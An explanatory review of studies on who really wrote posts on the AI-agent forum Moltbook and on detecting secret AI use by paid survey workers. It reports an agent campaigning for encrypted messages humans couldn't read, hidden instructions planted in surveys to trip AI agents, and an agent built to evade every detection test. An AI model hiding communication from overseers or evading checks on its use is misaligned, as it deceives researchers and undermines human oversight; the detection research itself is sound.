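The security company Wiz found a key to Moltbook's database in the code that the website sent to every visitor. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the key gave access to 1.5 million agents' login keys, so a stranger could have posted as any of them. Strangers could also edit existing posts. Moltbook fixed the problem within hours of Wiz's first message on January 31, but nobody can be sure who wrote the posts from the forum's first few days. Gal Nagli of Wiz told Fortune (2026) that nobody could verify whether an agent or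 a person had made a post.

The database listed about 17,000 owners behind the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. Anyone could register agents in bulk with a simple program, so the total was a poor measure of how many were active.

Most registered agents probably never posted, so the 88-to-1 ratio doesn't mean that each owner was writing for 88 agents. By March 9, Zerhoudi and colleagues had found only about 121,000 accounts that had posted. They matched agents to 106,916 owner accounts on X, nearly all of which controlled a single agent, and concluded that there were no bot farms. That conclusion is too strong, because one person can open many X accounts, and 71% of the owner accounts had a default picture and no description.

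### Li's timing test

Ning Li, of Tsinghua University, tried to separate independent agents from human-run ones by timing. An agent that follows its heartbeat should post at regular intervals, while a person sends prompts whenever they feel like it. Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ mean gap

Dividing by the mean lets an account that posts hourly be compared with one that posts daily. Here are two invented accounts with five posts each:

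| | Regular account | Erratic account |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps between posts | 4, 4.5, 3.5 and 4 hours | 0.1, 0.4, 1.5 and 14 hours |
| Mean gap | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| Standard deviation | 0.35 hours | 5.8 hours |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.09 | 1.45 |

Li classified only accounts with at least five posts, treating those below 0.5 as autonomous, those above 1.0 as human-influenced and those in between as ambiguous. Li left out comments, because agents can reply to a mention at any time, and ignored gaps of less than a second between posts as duplicates.

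Of the 55,932 Moltbook accounts active in the first two weeks, 9,838 (18%) had posted enough to be labelled. Of these, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced and 29.9% were ambiguous.

### What irregular timing can and cannot show

A high score doesn't show whether a person typed the posts or prompted an agent to write them, and the difference matters a great deal for claims about AI. If a person typed a manifesto against humanity, it isn't evidence about AI. If the owner asked an agent for one, it shows that a model will write a manifesto on request, which is less surprising than a model writing one unprompted.

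An account that posts irregularly may still be run without a person. Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*, notes that an agent may wake early because someone mentioned it, retry after a rate limit, or stop because its owner's laptop is off. It may also read the forum on schedule and decide not to post. Lewis argues that very regular posting can settle whether an account is automated, while irregular posting is only a piece of evidence.

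Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99 of the 100 most active long-running accounts were irregular by the same measure. One account had a median gap of 0.012 seconds across 58,995 posts and comments, so software was clearly sending them. This shows that irregular accounts can be fully automatic, but it doesn't directly refute Li, because bursts of comments may explain much of the irregularity.

Moltbook's own change of schedule could also have made agents look human-influenced. If an agent had posted exactly as instructed, every four hours from January 29 and then every 30 minutes from February 5 to February 10, the coefficient of variation of the gaps between its posts would be about 1.2, and Li's method would count it as human-influenced.

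Regular timing doesn't prove independence either. If an owner tells an agent to promote a cryptocurrency every four hours, Li's method will label it autonomous. Accounts with that label posted a median of 11.3 times a day, about twice as often as the four-hour schedule allows, so many were probably following some other routine.

Li looked for independent signs of human involvement that might support the timing results. In the first version of the paper, dated February 7, Li reported that irregular accounts were more likely to belong to X accounts with no followers and to use promotional or task-like language. Five days later, in a version with more data and a revised method, Li found no significant association between timing and either sign. Cramér's V was 0.04 for both, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association).

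Li interprets this as evidence that the three signs measure different kinds of human influence. That's possible, but we would see the same result if timing had little to do with human influence. Li does report that some clusters of spam came entirely from irregular accounts, including 118 identical posts asking for votes. Identical posts are at least as likely to come from a script as from a person typing.

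### The shutdown

The other signs offer no support, so Li relies mainly on what happened after a shutdown. Following the security breach, Moltbook went offline for what Li says was about 44 hours and cancelled every agent's login key, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li reports that human-influenced accounts came back first: 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall.

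The comparison seems to be out of date. The 36.9% figure fits the first version of the paper, in which 36.8% of accounts were irregular. The second version puts that share at 54.8% but leaves the test unchanged. Against 54.8%, the difference would still be large, at 33 percentage points instead of 51.

Another passage in the paper gives a conflicting account of who returned first. Li writes that heartbeat-driven agents needed no reconfiguration and "resumed posting before human operators re-engaged", citing as evidence that 47.9% of accounts active from February 3 to 6 looked autonomous. The two percentages could both be right, because one covers six hours and the other several days, but the explanations contradict each other. If Moltbook cancelled every key, no agent could return until a person reconnected it, and a quick return mainly shows that the owner was paying attention.

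The shutdown dates are also confusing. Li's methods section dates the shutdown from 17:35 UTC on January 31 to 13:25 on February 3, about 68 hours. A start at the same time on February 1 would make it 44 hours. Either way, the forum should have been silent on February 2, yet Li counts 101 comments from four accounts that day, and Lewis quotes a post from that date.

A long shutdown, if there was one, could also have distorted the classification, because Li doesn't mention removing that gap from the calculation. An agent that posted exactly every four hours from January 29 to February 10, except for one gap of 44 hours, would have 57 gaps of 4 hours and one of 44, with a mean of 4.7 hours and a standard deviation of 5.2. Its coefficient of variation would be 1.11, so it would count as human-influenced even though it otherwise posted on a fixed schedule.

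### Where the six viral themes began

Li then searched for the first post on each of six themes, checked the timing of the account behind it, and compared how common the theme was before and after the shutdown.

| Theme | Timing of the first account | Fall in share of posts | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold, from 10.2% to 4.0% | Probably started by a person |
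| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold, from 0.51% to 0.18% | Probably started by a person |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably started by a person |
| Hostility to humans | Ambiguous | 7.2-fold, from 0.43% to 0.06% | Probably started by a person |
| "My human" | Unclassified | 3.9-fold, from 17.2% to 4.4% | Suggested by Moltbook |
| Secret languages | Unclassified | 1.6-fold, from 0.75% to 0.48% | Mixed |

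The conclusion about the phrase "my human" is the most convincing, because agents that used it were following a prompt. Moltbook's instructions suggested that agents share something they had helped "your human" with.

Li stresses that no theme began with a clearly autonomous account. But only four of the accounts that started themes had a timing label, and 15.3% of all labelled accounts looked autonomous. If those four had been picked at random from the labelled accounts, the chance that none would look autonomous is 0.847⁴, or about 51%.

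The search for first posts was also crude. Li's keywords for consciousness included "awareness" and "existence", and the earliest match was a post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. Li thought it read like careful human writing, although a language model could easily produce such a post. Its author was apparently an account named Dominus, since Lewis cites a post by Dominus on the same subject. Later that day Dominus posted two comments 0.43 seconds apart, the second 601 characters long, so software must have been sending them, whatever the timing of the account's posts suggested.

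The declines after the shutdown are hard to interpret because the whole forum had changed. Casual chat fell by 60%, and promotional posts rose from 20% to 28%. Also, if human-run accounts came back first, themes that depended on people should have recovered quickly, but most of them shrank.

Astral Codex Ten reports that the owner of the agent that founded Crustafarianism said it happened "while I slept", though the blog's author suspects that a person helped the religion spread. The owner had an interest in the more exciting story, but irregular timing isn't enough to contradict the owner's account.

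Li's evidence of manipulation is much stronger for comments. Four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, 32% of those Li collected up to February 5, and they posted nearly all of them on that day. When two of the accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between them was 12 seconds. Li attributes all four to one operator, though their comments were varied enough that there may have been several. A person almost certainly planned the campaign and used software to carry it out, so it isn't evidence of how AI agents choose to behave.

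### Other estimates of who wrote the posts

Propensity Labs' *Humans on Moltbook* estimated from the text of the 1,000 most popular posts that people had written about two thirds of them. A language model's judgement of style and "emotional authenticity" made up 70% of each post's score, and statistics such as variation in sentence length made up the rest. Propensity Labs reported no test of the method on posts whose authors were known, so its error rate is unclear.

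Of 93 posts that seemed to seek power, the same analysis attributed 54 to people. Such posts still made up a larger share of AI agents' posts (about 12%) than of people's posts (about 8%), a ratio of 1.43, but that difference could be due to chance even if every label is correct.

GPTZero's *We Analyzed 134 Moltbook Posts* reached a very different result. GPTZero sells software that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. The software classified 87.3% of the posts as AI-written, 5.2% as mixed and 6.0% as human. The eight posts it classified as human attracted about 42% of the comments.

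The two results may be compatible. If human posts get more attention, they will be more common among the most popular posts than in the forum as a whole. But eight posts are too few to show this, and one active thread could account for much of the 42%.

Neither method can be compared directly with Li's. If an owner asks an agent for a post about machine consciousness and publishes what it writes, GPTZero should classify the text as AI-written, while Li's method may class the account as human-influenced, and both would be right. Detectors also can't tell whether the idea came from the owner, so an AI-written post may not be spontaneous.

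### Studies that took the forum at its word

Several researchers analysed Moltbook as if every author were an AI. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) described the site as "populated exclusively by AI agents". *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (Dube, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) treated 361,605 posts as conversation between AIs.

*Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026) compared Moltbook with Reddit. A program that guessed authors from their writing style was right 89.6% of the time on Moltbook and 45.8% on Reddit, which the paper takes as a sign that individual agents are easier to recognise than people. Part of the difference could come from spam, since an account that repeats one template is easy to recognise whether a person or a model wrote the template.

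*Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) handles the problem better by acknowledging that nobody checked whether the accounts were non-human and limiting its conclusions to text that reads like an agent's. Readers can use those findings without assuming that either a person or an AI wrote the text.

### Which claims about AI survive

Some findings hold regardless of who wrote the posts. Zhang and colleagues counted 646 posts hostile to humans and 13,644 friendly ones among 137,000, so hostility was rare, although headlines suggested otherwise. Conversations were also shallow. Holtz found that 93.5% of comments received no reply, and Zhang and colleagues found that only 4.1% of pairs of accounts interacted in both directions.

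The shallow conversations on Moltbook reflect the site's instructions as well as the models, which makes it hard to conclude from them that AI agents don't hold conversations. Zerhoudi and colleagues point out that until March, Moltbook's checklist had no step telling agents to look for replies to their own posts. Agents mostly did what the checklist said. When Moltbook limited what new accounts could do, those accounts' first-day activity fell by 88%.

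There is good evidence that some agents wrote about their own situation. Lewis studied an account named eudaemon_0, which posted 6,224 comments in 11 days. It posted two of them, each more than 700 characters long, within a thousandth of a second of each other, faster than anyone could have typed them. Its posts accurately described how it rebuilt its identity from files each time it woke up. It also adopted *ikhlas*, an Islamic term for sincerity, from another agent and kept using it.

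That shows a model can apply general ideas to its own files and pick up vocabulary from other agents, but not that the agent chose the subject. Lewis argues that early posts about Moltbook can't have come from training data, because developers had finished training the models before the forum opened. The information must have been in the text the agent was reading at the time, but that text includes its owner's instructions. OpenClaw's standard SOUL.md file currently begins "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone," so an agent that reads it and then reflects on who it is has followed a suggestion.

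Alarming behaviour can have an ordinary explanation too. For example, eudaemon_0 campaigned for agents to have encrypted messages that humans couldn't read. According to Astral Codex Ten, its owner had built an app for that.

An agent's account of its own life isn't reliable evidence either. One claimed that it "used to spend weeks" debating software design, which no agent could do at the time. Astral Codex Ten suggests looking for real causes and effects outside the forum. For example, if agents founded a religion that forbade using tools on the Sabbath, their owners could check whether the agents stopped using tools that day.

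Researchers can avoid much of the uncertainty by running the agents themselves. For *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), researchers put their own agents on Moltbook for a week with a shared checklist, woke them every 20 minutes and recorded about 400 sessions per agent. They sometimes restarted sessions by hand after technical failures, but they knew what instructions each agent had received. Li acknowledges that the timing method has no known cases like these to check it against. Testing it on these agents would show how often it mistakes an automatic account for one that a person is prompting.

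## How many paid workers secretly use AI, and how can it be detected?

Estimates of secret AI use among crowdworkers range from under 10% in recent studies on Prolific to more than 80% in a 2025 experiment on Mechanical Turk. The platform and the task account for much of the difference. Estimates also differ because some researchers count everyone who pasted text from elsewhere, while others count only software that filled in a whole survey by itself. A record of how someone typed an answer is usually better evidence than the answer's style, but no method is reliable enough to prove that every worker it flags used AI.

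### The first estimate

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, made an early estimate of how many paid workers secretly use AI, six months after ChatGPT came out. They offered Mechanical Turk workers $1 for a 100-word summary of a medical research abstract, a job they expected to take about four minutes. They collected 46 summaries from 44 workers.

To find the AI-written ones, they first tried GPTZero's detector on ten summaries they had generated with ChatGPT, and it recognised six. They then trained a detector for this one task on 128 summaries people had written before ChatGPT existed and 320 that ChatGPT had written. The new detector was right 97% to 99% of the time on summaries it hadn't seen.

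The detector rated 21 of the 46 summaries (46%) as more likely AI than human, and 15 (33%) as at least 98% likely to be AI. The often-quoted range of 33% to 46% comes from these two cut-offs. Chance adds more uncertainty than the choice of cut-off, since the 95% confidence intervals for the two figures together run from 20% to 61%.

The researchers also logged what each worker typed and pasted. Workers had pasted something into 41 of the 46 summaries, but often it was a phrase from the abstract. Thirteen of the 41 shared little wording with the abstract, and the detector attributed ten of those to AI. It classified all five fully typed summaries as human, which is reassuring, though five is a small number.

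Summarising a medical abstract is tedious for a person and easy for a chatbot, so this task probably encouraged more AI use than most.

### Asking workers not to use AI

*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) repeated the task on Prolific that July. When workers received no instructions about AI, about a third of their summaries seemed to come from a model. The researchers then divided 720 new workers into nine groups to test ways of discouraging AI use.

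Some groups received a direct instruction not to use ChatGPT or other AI. Others received an indirect one, to summarise the abstract in their own words. The researchers also made AI harder to use for some workers, by showing the abstract as an image or by blocking copy and paste. The detector produced these estimates of AI use:

| | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | Copy and paste blocked |
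|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect request | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

A direct request combined with an obstacle reduced estimated AI use by just over 40%, which the researchers describe as roughly half. The indirect request alone had no effect. Each figure could be off by four to seven percentage points, so small differences between neighbouring cells mean little.

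The direct request may have discouraged workers from admitting AI use more than from using it. On its own, the request lowered the detector's estimate of AI use by less than four points, but the share of workers who said they had used ChatGPT fell from 15.8% to 3.0%. The researchers also identified 31 workers with a stricter test, which looked for implausibly fast work and stray text from ChatGPT's website. Only 11 of them admitted using AI.

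The obstacles also have drawbacks. A researcher who blocks pasting can no longer use the paste log to identify who used a chatbot. Workers who received the direct request kept fewer of the abstract's important keywords in their summaries, perhaps because they avoided copying its phrases.

### Estimates since 2024

Christoforou, Demartini and Otterbacher (2024), in *Generative AI in Crowdwork for Web and Social Media Research*, twice surveyed workers on Mechanical Turk, Clickworker and Prolific about their own use of AI. The answers didn't change between surveys but varied greatly by platform. Mechanical Turk workers said they used AI much more often than the others did.

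Self-reports can also make AI use look more common than it is in any one study. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which 34.3% of a Prolific sample said they used AI to answer open-ended questions. If they meant that they had done so at least once, the share who use it in a particular survey could be much lower.

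Between May and July 2025, researchers logged the keystrokes of 928 people on Prolific in three studies. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* reports that about 9% submitted text that they apparently hadn't typed, even though the researchers had tried to deter them. Some of that text may have come from websites or other people rather than AI. The suspected cheaters were more than twice as likely as others to share a location with another participant, so some may have had someone else take part for them.

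Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, compared suspected AI use on Prolific and Mechanical Turk. In July and August 2025, they gave the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy to 50 people on Prolific and 49 on Mechanical Turk, all in the US with approval rates above 98%. They counted people as suspected AI users if they admitted using AI or if their copying and pasting followed a suspicious pattern. Suspected users made up 8% of the Prolific group and 83.7% of the Mechanical Turk group.

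About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, while nobody on Prolific did. Some of the 49 may therefore have been a few people with many accounts, or a group working together. If so, the 83.7% fairly describes the data a researcher would have bought that summer, but it is a poor estimate of the share of individual workers who use AI.

Xu and Malkin tried three changes as well:

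- A ten-minute version of the survey on Prolific produced 2% suspected use, so the longer survey didn't seem to tempt more people.
- When they asked Prolific participants to agree not to use AI, the suspected share was zero. But only four people had been suspects in the original group of 50, so the drop could be due to chance.
- Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk left at least 27.5% suspected use. Another problem took its place, as 29.4% of participants gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy.

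In a survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 44% of researchers had come across AI answers, which is different from the share of workers who use AI. A researcher who has run many studies has had more chances to see an AI answer, and the figure was 60% among those with more than five years' experience.

### Software that completes whole surveys

A worker who pastes in a chatbot's answers still has to open the survey and click through it, but an AI agent that controls a web browser can do this for them. Westwood built such an agent and tested it in 6,000 trials of the attention checks that researchers use to catch careless participants. It passed 99.8% of them.

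This showed that an agent could get through a survey, but not how many do. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood and others confuse three things: people who use AI to help with their answers, agents that complete a survey when someone gives them the link, and agents that hold platform accounts and take part repeatedly on their own. An agent of the last kind would have to build up a believable history and get past the platform's device and identity checks. The distinction is sound, although one of the letter's five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

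*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms for signs of automation. It flagged 11% to 16% of respondents on Mechanical Turk and 1% or less on every other platform. The lead author, Andrew Gordon of Prolific, told Retraction Watch (*Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*) that the flagged responses were poor, whereas the chatbots his team tested on the survey outperformed people. The flagged respondents were therefore probably not chatbots but the simple scripts that have troubled online surveys for decades.

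Prolific paid for the study and owns the checking tool. Westwood told Retraction Watch that outsiders can't verify the result because Prolific hasn't let them examine the tool.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, used a more open method and found more suspicious responses. They put 12 tests into a survey and gave it to 211 people in person, with research assistants present, to find out how often people fail. Seven of the tests were useless, either because people often failed them or because AI agents rarely did. The other five included typing patterns, hidden instructions for AI and a question that people usually can't answer but a model can. The researchers then ran the survey on seven platforms:

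| Participants | Number | Failed the typing test | Failed at least one of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| In person | 211 | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 3.8% | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 7.9% | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 9.5% | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 102 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk (through CloudResearch) | 100 | 37.0% | 41.0% |

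The last column overstates AI use, because some people fail without using AI. If the tests catch every AI user and wrongly flag 2.4% of everyone else, the true share is

(share flagged − 2.4%) ÷ (100% − 2.4%).

The corrected estimates of agent use are about 3.7% for Prolific and 39.5% for Mechanical Turk. With 12 failures among 200 people, the Prolific figure is not clearly different from zero. Both estimates still include some people who were not agents, because someone at home can look up an answer or paste in text, while a person sitting beside a research assistant can't.

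Both studies could be right about Mechanical Turk, because Gordon's team looked mainly for automated software, while the typing test also catches people who paste. Either way, Mechanical Turk did far worse than the other platforms, and it stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

The seven-platform study could also have missed agents good enough to pass. To check, the researchers invited experts to build agents that could escape detection. Six agents whose designers knew nothing about the tests were caught every time. A seventh, whose designer knew all the tests and could practise on them, was never caught. But it took 22.5 minutes, against 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. AI agents have been getting cheaper, so this is less reassuring for future surveys.

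Many commercial agents don't try to hide their use of AI. In February 2026 Xu and Malkin told three of them to complete the drone survey, 90 times each. Google's Gemini refused every time. When the survey asked for answers without AI, Anthropic's Claude refused all 30 times and Perplexity's agent went ahead in seven of 30. Of the 63 surveys the agents completed, 61 disclosed the use of AI when a question asked about it. Such a question is easy to include, but it catches only careless cheats, because a determined user could presumably instruct an agent to lie.

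### Why the estimates differ

The rate of AI use depends heavily on the task. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* puts reported AI use near one third for writing-heavy crowd work. The summarising task on Prolific produced a similar figure in 2023, while the drone survey on the same platform, which asked a few short opinion questions, produced 8% two years later. This doesn't show that AI use on Prolific fell, because the tasks differed.

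Platforms differ in how they recruit and check workers. Mechanical Turk had problems with careless and fraudulent answers long before ChatGPT, so some of the AI use there may be a continuation of those problems.

Researchers also mean different things by AI use. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes partial use, such as polishing a sentence or translating a question, from having an agent complete the whole study. Estimates based on pasted text mix the two and also count people who pasted something harmless.

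The 2025 preprint *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* describes "evidently LLM-mediated responses in up to 45% of submissions". The published version instead gives 45% as the share of participants in a Prolific pilot who copied or pasted anything on a page with an open question. Many of their answers looked artificial, and one included the sentence "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do". But 45% is at best an upper limit on the share who pasted from a chatbot, since some may only have copied a word to look it up.

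Paste logs can also undercount AI use, because they miss workers who retype a chatbot's answer or use a browser extension that fills in the text. Each estimate therefore covers one kind of behaviour, and two studies are comparable only if they counted the same kind.

### AI-text detectors and human readers

An AI-text detector looks for wording patterns that are more common in a model's writing than in people's. In Veselovsky's study, the general detector GPTZero missed four AI-written summaries out of ten, while a detector that the researchers trained on the same task made almost no mistakes. Training such a detector requires human answers to the same question from before chatbots, which few researchers have.

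*Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) describes a way to get reliable material for testing detectors. It takes answers to three surveys from before 2020, which people must have written themselves, and has language models produce matching ones. Some models revise a person's answer, some write a new one, and some complete the whole survey as an agent. The share of the old answers that a detector flags is its rate of false accusations.

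However, people's writing may have changed since then. Rilla and colleagues point to evidence that people have picked up some of ChatGPT's habits in speech, so a detector that rarely misjudged human answers from 2019 may wrongly flag more of today's. Survey answers are also short, so there is less text to analyse.

Human readers can detect AI use better than one might expect, at least for now. Xu and Malkin had two researchers rate every response for signs of AI. The two mostly agreed, and the logs supported their suspicion for 80% of the people they suspected. They also missed some people whose logs indicated AI use, and a worker who asks a chatbot for a plain, short answer will be harder to spot.

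Some questions make AI use easier to detect. Xu and Malkin asked participants whom they would most like to have dinner with. Sixteen of the 46 suspected AI users named a scientist, including six who chose Alan Turing, but only one of the other 153 participants named a scientist. The others often picked a relative, a friend or a performer.

### Typing and paste logs

A small program in the survey page can record each key press and each time the participant copies or pastes. Researchers then compare the record with the final answer. If someone submits a 300-character reply after pressing 20 keys, they didn't type it.

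About 31% of participants in the drone survey copied or pasted something at least once. A single paste is weak evidence of AI use, so Xu and Malkin used stricter rules. They flagged people who copied text from the survey and also pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, and people who pasted an answer to every open question. One participant pasted text that included "Ask ChatGPT", a label from ChatGPT's website, and deleted that label before submitting.

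Zhang, Walatka and colleagues' most effective test checked for unusually fast or evenly paced typing, too few key presses and suspicious pasting, while allowing for autocomplete. It flagged every commercial agent that worked unaided and none of the 211 people who took the survey in person. When a person helped OpenAI's Atlas agent, the test flagged only 63% of cases.

A typing log shows that text came from somewhere else, but not where. A person who drafts answers in a word processor because the browser has crashed before leaves the same record as one who pastes from a chatbot. In Xu and Malkin's tests of AI agents, Perplexity's agent pasted its answers, while Claude entered text without any of the usual keyboard signals. The absence of those signals is also a clue to AI use.

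### Completion times

In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 28 of the 44 researchers who had seen AI answers treated unusually fast work as a sign of AI use. The evidence that AI users work faster is mixed. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, the published version of the 2023 Prolific study, reports that workers who admitted using AI spent about 22% less time on their summaries. In Xu and Malkin's drone survey, suspected AI users were slower, taking a median of about 10 minutes compared with about 6 for everyone else, although the difference could be due to chance.

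That comparison is hard to interpret because it is mostly between two platforms. Of the 46 suspected users, 41 came from Mechanical Turk, while 145 of the 153 others came from Prolific. Mechanical Turk workers may have been doing several jobs at once, whether or not they used AI. The same problem affects the dinner question and the finding that suspected users did worse on a reading-comprehension check.

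A very fast answer is a good reason to suspect that someone didn't read the question, but response time alone doesn't show whether they used AI.

### Hidden instructions and tests of presence

Researchers can hide text on a page, for example in white on a white background, that tells an AI to give an unlikely answer. An agent that reads the page's underlying text may follow the instruction, and so may a chatbot if a worker pastes the whole page into it. Two of the five effective tests in the seven-platform study worked this way.

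Hidden instructions catch only tools that read them. A worker who photographs the screen or retypes the question won't pass them on, and Rilla and colleagues warn that advanced agents may notice and ignore them. The tests can also produce false alarms. Adding the two hidden-instruction tests raised the number of in-person participants who failed at least one test from three to five, though none of them could have been an agent. Blind workers are at particular risk because their screen readers may read the hidden text aloud.

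Other tests check whether a person is present. *Dynamic Optical Test for Bot Identification (DOT-BI)* (2025) describes short clips in which a number is visible only through motion. In a trial, 99.5% of 182 people read the number correctly, and none of the advanced models tested could. Models are getting better at interpreting video, so the test may stop working. Google's reCAPTCHA v3, which scores visitors without giving them a puzzle, added little in the seven-platform study. On Prolific, it flagged nobody whom the other four tests had missed.

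### Scoring workers against one another

Typing logs and text detectors are of little use when a worker only has to click "toxic" or "not toxic". *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for such tasks that doesn't require anyone to know the right answers.

Two workers who copy the same model agree almost perfectly, so rewarding agreement alone would reward copying. The researcher therefore has a language model label the questions as well, and compares workers only on questions to which the model gave the same label. A worker's score is how often they agree with another worker on the same question, minus how often the two workers' answers match on different questions.

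Suppose a model labels 100 comments as toxic, but people who read them consider only 60 toxic. Two careful workers agree on 90% of the comments. Their answers to different comments would match 52% of the time by chance (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), so each scores 0.90 − 0.52 = 0.38. A worker who copies the model answers "toxic" every time. The copier's answers match a careful worker's 60% of the time whether the comments are the same or different, so the copier scores zero. Two copiers also score zero, because their answers match 100% of the time in both comparisons.

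Zhang, Pang and colleagues tested this on real labels for offensive comments and on people's preferences between chatbot answers. They replaced some of the workers with simulated cheats, who copied GPT-4, guessed, or nearly always gave the most common answer. They then measured the chance that a randomly chosen genuine worker scored higher than a randomly chosen cheat, which is 50% for a useless method. On four sets of labels, the average was between 85% and 94%, compared with 60% to 80% for counting plain agreement.

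A method that is right in 85% of comparisons ranks a cheat above a genuine worker in about one out of seven. Some workers presumed genuine scored below the average cheat, perhaps because they had harder questions or had cheated in the original data. The method also depends on the researcher using the same model as the cheats, or a similar one, and it can miss workers who form their own opinion and then combine it with the model's.

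The method will also become less reliable as models improve, because it rewards judgement that people share and the model lacks. If a model's labels matched people's almost perfectly, honest workers would score close to zero too.

### How much is a flag worth?

Even an accurate detector can make many false accusations if few workers use AI. Suppose it catches 90% of AI users and wrongly flags 2% of honest workers. If a share p of workers use AI, the share of flags that are correct is

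0.90 × p ÷ (0.90 × p + 0.02 × (1 − p)).

For 1,000 workers, that works out as follows:

| Share who use AI | AI users flagged | Honest workers flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 20 | 31% |
| 3% | 27 | 19 | 58% |
| 8% | 72 | 18 | 80% |
| 30% | 270 | 14 | 95% |

Every row uses the same detector. A researcher who rejects every flagged worker will be wrong about one time in 20 if 30% of workers use AI, and about two times in five if only 3% do. Most platforms in the recent studies are closer to the low end, so a flag on Prolific deserves more doubt than the same flag on Mechanical Turk.

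Companies' accuracy figures need similar care. Prolific advertises that its check was right 100% of the time when it flagged an AI agent or bot in the company's tests. In the test Retraction Watch describes, the tool caught all 125 surveys that AI had completed and flagged none of the 124 that people had. That is a good result, but a tool that wrongly flags 2.4% of people would still have about a one in 20 chance of flagging none out of 124. AI completed half of those surveys, but on most platforms its share may be 1% or less. At that level, even a 1% false-alarm rate would make about half the flags wrong.

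Combining tests can help, depending on how the researcher combines them. If two tests like the one in the table make independent mistakes, and the researcher accuses only workers who fail both, about 98% of accusations are correct even when just 3% of workers use AI. However, this catches only 81% of AI users. In practice the mistakes often overlap, because someone who writes in a word processor will fail both a paste test and a keystroke count. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues flagged anyone who failed any of their five tests, which is sensible for estimating an upper limit on AI use but would be harsh for deciding who gets paid.

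### What false accusations cost

Researchers often act on weak evidence. Of the 44 researchers in the Velutharambath survey who had seen AI answers, 28 relied on an AI-like writing style to identify them and only five used a detection tool. Seventeen rejected work, 17 blocked workers and seven withheld pay, while 13 did nothing.

A rejected worker can lose much more than the fee, because some studies admit only people with high approval rates. Xu and Malkin, for example, required a rate above 98%. If every researcher used a detector that wrongly flagged 2% of honest work, and rejected whatever it flagged, a typical honest worker's approval rate would settle at 98%, just too low to qualify. Workers who write in a second language may fare worse because they have more reason to use translation or grammar tools, as may workers who need software to help them type.

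Xu and Malkin avoided the problem by paying everyone, including workers they suspected of using AI. Researchers can leave a doubtful answer out of the analysis without punishing the person who gave it. Velutharambath and colleagues also recommend publishing the rules for excluding answers and running the analysis with and without them, so readers can judge whether the exclusions changed the result.

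But if nobody loses money for using AI, honest workers compete for places with people who may put in less effort for the same pay. Xu and Malkin think Prolific's complicated rejection rules, which protect workers, probably lead researchers to report too few cases. A reasonable compromise is to withhold pay only when the evidence is nearly conclusive, such as a chatbot's own label in the pasted text, and to let the worker reply first.

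Workers also need to know what counts as cheating. In the Velutharambath survey, 14 of 120 researchers said AI use is never acceptable in crowdsourcing, while 22 named editing or grammar correction as acceptable. A worker who uses AI to correct spelling can't know whether a researcher will treat it as fraud unless the instructions say so.

### Proof that a worker is a person

One proposal is to check that each account belongs to a real person. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a digital credential that lets someone show a website they are a person without revealing who they are. A government or another trusted body could issue the credential. Each person gets at most one, and cryptography prevents websites from using it to track the holder across sites.

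Limiting each credential to one account would help with part of the problem, because a single operator could no longer run dozens of agents under invented names or take many places in the same study. It might have reduced the cluster of related internet addresses that Xu and Malkin found on Mechanical Turk.

A credential shows only that its holder is a person, and a real person can still paste in a chatbot's answers. Prolific already advertises "100% human, ID-checked participants", as Rilla and colleagues note, and about 9% of the 928 people in the 2025 keystroke studies still sent in text that they apparently hadn't typed. People can also lend their accounts. Some AI agents are designed to hand control back to the user when they meet a test for bots, so a person can pass the test and let the agent do the rest.

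Someone has to observe the work to establish who did it. Xu and Malkin suggest asking participants, as a last resort, to record their screens, or having platforms provide locked browsers like those some universities use for exams. Rilla and colleagues mention live video sessions in which participants answer aloud. These methods intrude on people's privacy, and a screen recording won't show a phone on the desk.

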